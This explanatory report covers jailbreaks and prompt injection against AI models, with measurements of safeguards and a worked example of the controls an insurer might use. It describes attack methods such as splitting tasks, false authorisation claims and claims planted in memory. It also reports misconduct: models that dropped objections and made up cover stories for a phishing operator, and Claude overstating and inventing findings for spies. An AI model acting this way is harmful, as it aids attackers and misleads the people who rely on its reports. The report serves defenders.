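# Jailbroken AI models and the security controls organisations build around them

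## What a jailbreak is, and who is responsible for what

A jailbreak is input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Developers train large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, but users keep finding wordings that get past the training. This was mainly the developers' problem when the models only chatted. Companies have since built the models into their own products, where a model may read customers' emails, search internal records or move money, so a jailbreak is now a security problem for those companies too.

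The word "jailbreak" predates language models and may go back to Unix, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, a "jail", and where some users had tools for breaking out. It took on its modern sense when iPhone owners removed Apple's restrictions to install software of their choice. Owners of games consoles did much the same, and in 2011 Sony sued George Hotz and associates of a hacking group for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3. A phone or console maker can often release an update that fixes the flaw a jailbreak relies on. Jailbreaking a language model usually takes only text, and the developer has no single faulty line of code to fix.

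### What a deployed model receives

Most AI assistants involve two organisations. The provider develops and serves the model, and the deployer builds it into its own product or work. Both can give the model instructions before a user types anything.

OpenAI (2025), the provider of ChatGPT, describes this input in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The model receives a conversation, which is a list of messages, each labelled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from the deployer (OpenAI calls its business customers "developers") and hold standing instructions, such as that the assistant works for a recipe app and should keep to cooking. User messages normally hold what the person typed. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools.

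A tool is a function the model can call to read data or act, such as a database search or a payment. The instructions list the available tools and the format for calling each one. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. Ordinary software then runs the function and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. Because even an agent only writes text, a deployer that controls the software that runs the tools can program it to block calls.

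Many assistants also fetch documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a user asks a finance assistant for a company's net income. The application then pastes the company's results announcement, which neither the user nor the deployer wrote, into the conversation.

OpenAI ranks all these sources, with its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and quoted documents have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions in them. A user can give a document authority, for example by asking the assistant to follow the security steps on an internal wiki page. But if one of those steps turns off two-factor authentication, OpenAI wants the model to suspect tampering and check with the user before acting.

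### How a model comes to refuse

All of that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes down this behaviour, trains its models towards it and tests them against it. Some rules apply whoever is asking. Even if a deployer tells a library assistant that it may print any book in full, the model should still refuse to reproduce a copyrighted one.

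OpenAI says models do not fully match the document partly because training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. Jailbreaks exploit gaps of this kind. NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two families. The first uses requests in a form that the safety training never covered but the model can still read. The second sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Testers have so far found jailbreaks for every model they have examined, so providers add other protections.

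One of these is the filter, a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Providers also monitor accounts for misuse and can ban the people behind it. Refusal training, filters and account monitoring make up the model safeguards.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A reader jailbreaks the library assistant if they ask for the whole text of a copyrighted children's book, get a refusal, and rephrase the request until the model prints the book. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions planted in material it reads, such as an email or web page. For example, a reader might ask for a summary of the book's online reviews, and the assistant might recommend one reviewer's own novel because the reviewer added a line instructing any AI that reads the page to do so.

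The attacker in the jailbreak is the user, while the attacker in the prompt injection is a third party who may never touch the assistant. As NIST points out, the user is often the one harmed by an injection. A second difference probably matters more to a company. A model that refused every forbidden request could still follow the reviewer's line, because recommending a novel is an ordinary, permitted task for a library assistant.

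Providers train models to disregard instructions in documents, but there are reasons to doubt that this training can ever fully work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and only predicts the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a system that can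 be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST calls it "direct" prompt injection when the user overrides the deployer's instructions, and "indirect" when a third party plants instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. He also objected to an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more useful to a defender because it is based on how the attacker gets in. However, it does not easily fit one of the Model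 Spec's examples, in which a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The customer is trying to override the dealer's rule, but OpenAI trains its models to uphold a deployer's rules against a user's wishes, so a customer who succeeds has jailbroken the model.

A deployer has to plan for both attacks because the defences barely overlap. Vetting customers can catch dishonest ones, but the deployer also has to clean up incoming emails, which may come from strangers. The attacks can also combine, since planted text may contain a jailbreak. A successful attack of either kind produces a hijacked assistant, meaning a company's own AI assistant that is following an attacker's instructions.

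### The example insurer

What a hijacking costs depends on what the assistant can reach, and an invented company makes that easier to work through. The example insurer does not exist, and all its figures are illustrations. It has 400,000 customer records. Its assistant handles 50,000 requests a day, and it can:

- read claim emails;
- search claims;
- issue payments of up to $500.

Anyone can send the insurer a claim email, so strangers write part of the model's input every day. The search tool brings customers' details into the same conversation, and the payment tool makes payments based on the model's text. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Here, direct access means free use of everything on the list.

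### Five ideas from ordinary computer security

Most of the protections for such an assistant are older than language models, and so is their vocabulary.

Authentication is checking who someone is. Microsoft's *Define authentication and authorization* gives the example of a shopper who pays by credit card and shows a driving licence to prove that the name on the card is theirs. NIST's definition also covers programs and devices, and an assistant that calls other systems needs an identity too. Authorisation is deciding what that person or program may do. For example, a clerk who has proved who they are may still not be allowed to approve a payment.

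Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access it needs for its current task. NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry describes this as "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". When the insurer's assistant answers a question about one claim, it needs access to that claim but not to other customers' records.

Defence in depth means layering several protections so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. *Defense-in-Depth*, from the Center for Internet Security, justifies this on the grounds that no single measure can stop every threat.

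A compensating control is a protection added because another one cannot be made reliable enough. NIST defines the term more narrowly, as a control that an organisation uses in place of one from a standard list and that gives comparable protection. The insurer's $500 limit is a compensating control in the broader sense. It doesn't make the model harder to manipulate, but it caps the loss from any one bad payment, provided that ordinary software enforces it. If the limit is only written in the model's instructions, an attacker can try to make the model ignore it.

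### Who runs which protection

Microsoft's guidance for its cloud customers generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security, so the customer's share depends on what it buys. With a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot, the vendor runs both the model and the application around it, but the customer must still manage how people use the service and secure the data. A company that builds its own assistant on a hosted model is also responsible for the application. One that brings its own model must secure that too, even on rented machines. Microsoft recommends starting with the finished product because it leaves the customer least to secure. Microsoft sells that product, but the advice is sound for a company without specialists.

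The example insurer has built its own assistant, so its main choice is between using a hosted model and running one itself.

| Protection | Hosted model | Model the organisation runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Provider | Original developer; the organisation must check that it suits the job |
| Filters on input and output | Provider runs general ones; deployer adds its own | Organisation |
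| Monitoring for misuse | Provider watches the deployer's account; deployer watches its own users | Organisation |
| Security of the model and its servers | Provider | Organisation, with a cloud company if it rents the machines |
| Authentication and authorisation of the assistant's users | Deployer | Organisation |
| Choice of data and tools, and limits on each | Deployer | Organisation |
| Records of tool calls, and response to an attack | Deployer | Organisation |

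An organisation that runs its own model often starts from an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run or alter. The downloaded model retains any refusal training the developer gave it, but it comes without the filters and account monitoring of a hosted service, so the organisation has to supply those or go without. The organisation also needs to protect its copy from tampering because, as NIST notes, someone who can modify the parameters can remove the refusals.

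The deployer remains responsible for access, data, tools and records in both columns, and no provider could take these over entirely, because it lacks the information. OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through its service cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the deployer, and that it rarely has information about a user's full situation or the safeguards outside the model. A call that pays $480 on a storm-damage claim looks the same to the provider whether the claim is genuine or an attacker wrote the email behind it. The insurer has the policy, the claim history and the customer's bank details on file, and can have its own software check the payment against them before any money moves.

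## How far a model's own safeguards can be relied on

No provider promises that its model will always refuse what it should. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. But some safeguards take enormously more work to get past than others, and testers have begun to measure how much. A deployer needs those measurements to decide how much protection to add of its own.

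### Why refusal cannot be guaranteed

A model's refusal is a learned tendency, unlike a payment limit that ordinary software enforces, and it is usually weaker for requests that look very different from the training examples. The model also receives the provider's rules and the attacker's text in one stream, as David C pointed out about prompt injection, so the attacker's wording can affect how the model interprets the rules.

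The model cannot verify a claim of permission. An engineer testing a company's server and a thief trying to break into it can type the same request, including the claim that the owner has consented. A human consultant could ask for a signed contract and phone the client, but the model usually has only the conversation to go on. A provider could train the model to refuse both requests, but would then turn away many honest customers.

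Some attackers can get past a model's safeguards without lying to it. CybersecAsia, a security news site, describes research led by the Alan Turing Institute on coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot. The system under test rejected the vast majority of direct malicious requests, but complied with every request when the researchers split it into a series of harmless-looking steps.

Safeguards may also have a mathematical limit. According to CybersecAsia, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argued in June 2026 that no finite system of safeguards can guarantee complete protection against an attacker who adapts. The argument draws on ideas like those in Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such a result would establish that a successful attack always exists, but not how long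 it would take to find, which matters more to most defenders.

### Repeated tries

An attacker who meets a refusal can usually try again, and may need only one success. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds, and n the number of tries. Each try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

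If a model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 63% in 100 tries and 99.3% in 500. A 99% refusal rate therefore offers little protection against someone who can automate the attempts.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the example insurer's 50,000 daily requests is an attempted attack and that each attempt has a 1% chance of working. The assistant then faces 50 attempts a day. The chance that at least one succeeds is 39.5% on any given day and 99.3% over ten days.

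Real attempts are not independent. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, while someone who keeps resending a wording the model reliably refuses will do worse. Still, the formula helps explain why providers monitor accounts as well as training their models, since training reduces p and monitoring reduces n. If a provider bans an account after ten suspicious requests, its owner has had a 9.6% chance of success, compared with 99.3% for 500 tries. The owner can open another account, but this takes time and leaves more evidence.

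### Layers that fail together

How much a second layer of protection helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first.

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% (10% of 10%) if their failures are independent. If every attack that gets past one also gets past the other, the combined miss rate is still 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. If half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, the combined miss rate is 5%. Over 20 tries, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 18% with independent filters and 88% with filters that always fail together.

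Attackers try to make several safeguards fail at once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. Filters are often weaker models than the ones they protect, so an attacker can converse with the main model in a language or encoding that the filter does not understand. Two weak filters that read the same text could easily share this blind spot. A vendor who multiplies the miss rates of several layers assumes that the layers fail independently, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has tested them together against the same attacks.

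Layers of defence are less likely to fail together if they examine different things. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends that providers check the user's input, the model's reasoning, its final output and its internal activity. For instance, an attacker might hide a dangerous answer from an output filter by getting the model to encode it, while the reasoning that produced the answer is still in plain language.

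### How provider filters work

The best-documented provider filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, some disguised as they would be in a jailbreak. Anthropic then trains the classifiers, which are smaller models, on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

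In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. To save money, a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The system also uses probes, small programs that check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. Timm and colleagues think such probes are in many cases harder to fool than filters that only read text, because a probe draws on the model's own processing of a disguised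 request.

Every filter needs a threshold for blocking. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, which users notice when the model refuses a reasonable request.

The margin also helps in judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only behaviour inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden requests of a given kind. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they let a user keep asking the follow-up questions that a long, difficult project requires.

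### What the UK institute found

AISI's testers work with leading AI companies and act as attackers. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, among models released up to October 2025. AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long experts need to find a jailbreak. In one comparison, its testers attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests related to biological weapons. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the testers had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

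The comparison covers only two unnamed models and one kind of misuse. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. That time depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and it can fall sharply overnight if someone publishes the method.

Davies also gave figures that show how uneven the protection is:

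- **By request:** the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
- **By provider:** some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes, and others about five hours.
- **By access:** Davies gave no time for open-weight models, but reported much less progress where attackers can alter the parameters directly.

AISI adds that removing an open-weight model's refusals takes few resources, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already hold. Strong jailbreaks for these models took about as little time as those for the less well-defended hosted models.

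There is little evidence so far that more capable models are harder to trick. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition, and the test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to providers' targeted investment in separate classifiers and extra training. A deployer therefore can't infer from a model's general quality that its safeguards are good.

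### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four companies' flagship models in July 2026 and reported the results in dollars. Unlike AISI, it named the models.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand.

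The team tested these 1,500 attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round moved on to the full set of 72. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one area. An attack succeeded on a request if three automated graders judged the answer relevant, detailed and usable.

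| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

A random attack had a 6.3% chance of being universal against Grok 4.5, so by the repeated-tries formula, someone drawing attacks at random would have better-than-even odds of finding a universal one after 11 draws. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the chance was 1.8%, it would take 39 draws.

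The zeros are harder to interpret, because finding no working attacks in 1,000 random draws is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million, that rate would mean 300,000 working attacks. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The team didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, only whether they were specific enough for an expert to assess. But the counts for the weaker models are probably too low. When the team compared its graders with human judgements on 600 responses, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6%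 of the successful ones.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security. That is fair, and Timm and colleagues say much the same about their own test. But the test's gaps would matter more if Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed, because a test that leaves out many attacks may miss weaknesses. In this test, 231 expert-built attacks worked against the model. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, concluded that voluntary commitments by AI companies are not enough and that outsiders should set standards.

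Newer versions are not always safer. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model had about as many as its predecessor, or more. The ranking also predates the models that providers have released since July. Each change of model is therefore a reason for a deployer to test again.

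The results for Chinese open-weight models are worse. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time, depending on the subject. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. A joint evaluation by the US and UK institutes, published by NIST, found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, allow it to help develop cyberattacks.

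A buyer who types in a few dangerous questions and counts the refusals may learn almost nothing about how a model behaves under attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers added the same short piece of text to each one.

### Attackers who adapt

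FAR.AI used attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's behaviour, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But AISI's experts developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

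Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company, says that OpenAI's documentation for the model describes universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before launch, some of which took only hours to develop. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model after launch, so its clean result may partly reflect those fixes. Given the GPT-5.5 result, it's more likely that a fixed list of attacks misses jailbreaks that a skilled person could find in a few hours.

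Published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had blocked almost all attacks in their inventors' own tests, which tended to use fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and overcame most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Attackers have an advantage because they can study a defence after its design is fixed. A claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" is therefore weak evidence unless the testers could study the defence and change their attacks when they failed.

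Automation is also reducing the human effort these attacks need. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to one of the world's most capable models being withdrawn from the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

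Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and sent Anthropic an export control directive on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

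Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was minor and reached only into the safety margin.

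Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what anyone can get elsewhere. The case also shows why permission is hard to judge, since finding flaws in code is both daily work for software defenders and an attacker's first step.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

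Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that what still gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need. The figure covers only that technique, so a deployer can't tell from it how the classifier would perform against an attacker who changed the approach.

This also creates problems for companies that use the model. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which matters to companies that handle medical or financial records. A business that had built its assistant on Fable 5 alone would have lost it on a Friday evening without warning. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a company that had already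 tested its assistant on one of them could have switched.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much skill it requires, and how easily someone could find out about it. The same criteria would also help a deployer decide whether news of a jailbreak calls for action that day.

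### What strong safeguards achieve

Safeguards are useful despite these failures. Most people who might misuse a model are not professional jailbreakers, and a curious teenager or an angry customer will often give up after a few refusals. Against more determined attackers, a good defence can turn ten minutes' work into a day's, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the account and close it. When someone finds a jailbreak, the provider of a hosted model can fix the weakness for every customer at once.

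Delay also benefits society. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall, so dangerous abilities eventually become available in models without good safeguards. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that an ability is coming but most attackers can't yet use it. For example, software companies can use that time to fix vulnerabilities.

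These are good reasons to prefer a well-defended model. Jailbreaking the strongest model in FAR.AI's ranking costs more than a hundred times as much as jailbreaking the weakest, so the choice of provider is itself a security decision. However, that choice offers only limited protection, because providers concentrate their best safeguards on a short list of catastrophic uses.

### What they leave to the deployer

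Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI carried out targeted red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) for advanced cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Timm and colleagues chose to test weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers have put the most effort into safeguards there. They reason that if a model's defences fail in those areas, they are probably weak elsewhere too. But a model that withstands every request about nerve agents may still be easy to talk into breaking a company's own rules, such as a shop's refund policy.

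AISI notes that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of malicious request. It also suggests that requests with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without hindering honest users. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. By contrast, nearly everything a fraudster would ask the example insurer's assistant is something honest customers ask every day.

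Suppose the insurer has told its assistant never to pay a theft claim without a police report number. A fraudster writes that the police are on strike and that a manager has approved an exception. A classifier that looks for weapons and malware would not flag a $480 payout, so the insurer is relying only on the model's learned tendency to refuse. The model may well refuse, but Davies's figure of 10 minutes for requests outside biology gives a rough idea of how long that might last. Davies was testing requests that providers forbid, so a private business rule could be easier to break.

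An attacker motivated by money may still find a costly jailbreak worthwhile if it earns more than it costs. Suppose a fraudster values an expert's time at $150 an hour and a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop, about as long as it took for the better-defended model in AISI's comparison. The jailbreak costs $1,050, which three false payments of $480 would more than cover, and every later payment is profit if the jailbreak keeps working. The insurer can make the fraud less profitable by having its payment software require a police report number and check it against police records before paying any theft claim, however persuasive the email was.

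## What attackers do with jailbroken commercial models

A jailbreak can harm a company that has no AI assistant of its own. An attacker can open an account with a commercial provider, or steal someone else's access, and use the model to break into other organisations. Most of the public evidence comes from records that attackers left exposed and from reports by the providers whose models they used.

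### What the attackers' own logs show

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a record of each conversation on the user's machine. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of such logs from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. The logs are useful evidence because they include failures and the attackers were not writing for an audience, but they probably over-represent careless attackers.

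Talos found three kinds of activity. Some attackers used a model to build malicious tools. Others used one to expand a criminal business, for example with a chatbot that cheats people out of cryptocurrency. A third group used models to look for software vulnerabilities, and Talos often couldn't tell whether these users were authorised testers or criminals posing as them.

Talos found that attackers could usually get help by claiming to own the target, or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty (in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws). Some saved the claim in the model's long-term memory so that it applied to every later session. Talos saw no sophisticated jailbreaks, such as disguising requests in code.

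In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the operator's site, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that they were former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

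Models sometimes resisted attackers' requests. Several would-be bounty hunters had to argue with a model that requested proof of authorisation. A model refused another user's request to attack a live website, but in other conversations the same user only had to say "it's my own site" before the model attacked the site's passwords. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should not "trust model guardrails" and should build their own protections.

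### How much depends on the user

One attacker in the logs, who knew little about programming, wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many devices. The attacker claimed to be testing the protection on a home network, and after some questions the model wrote the tool. The attacker already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but had trouble getting them to connect. The attacker had to ask the model for every repair, and it kept objecting because the requests had by then made the real purpose fairly obvious. The attacker ended up with a basic tool and little ability to fix or improve it.

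The people behind Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins, were far more capable. They divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents, with 15 written playbooks for the different stages. No agent was given the whole plan, and the instructions used neutral wording, so each task looked harmless by itself. The toolkit could run an attack without human input, from researching a victim to securing lasting access. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

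Between these extremes, knowing how to run an attack seems to matter more than knowing how to program. Talos rates one operator, probably a French speaker, as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more competent intruder. This person used AI to turn public research on a known flaw in web software into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. The operator collected data from only 54 of the 9,180 hosts on the system's target list, or 0.6%, but each failed attempt took little effort because the system was automated. Automation helped a Brazilian tester less. The tester's model tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website and never logged in.

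### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

A provider can observe many more attackers than Talos could. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose these from all the accounts banned in that period because it knew enough about them to classify their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

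| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Hiding malicious code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling security defences | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most attackers therefore used the model to prepare for attacks, and few used it to navigate a network they had already entered. The balance shifted slightly during the year. Searching a victim's system for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while malware development fell by 12%.

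The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The scoring gives such activity a high weight, which may explain part of the gap. These users still warrant more concern, because they have already got inside somebody's systems.

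The user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (r = 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation). This seems to contradict Talos's finding because Talos looked at what attackers managed to do, while Anthropic's score measures how worrying the model's help was. The score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a novice who obtains working malware but never manages to use it can still score highly.

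### From one espionage group to many attackers

Guru and colleagues gave the maximum score of 100 to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts, but a handful of the intrusions succeeded before the ban.

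A human operator began each attack by entering a target. The group's software then split the job into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data they found. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for security firms and to be running defensive tests. The operators approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

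Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. With people doing only the rest, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance reporting passwords that didn't work.

Less than a year later, criminals and lone activists were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then anyone could download software, such as PentAGI, that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had built. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and breached at least 14. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data.

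### Espionage with self-repairing malware

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group publicly known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and focused especially on military drones.

The group had built AI workflows for most stages of an attack. These registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The group's main technique was to abuse the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services, and it stole mail from at least eight organisations this way. Its members stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

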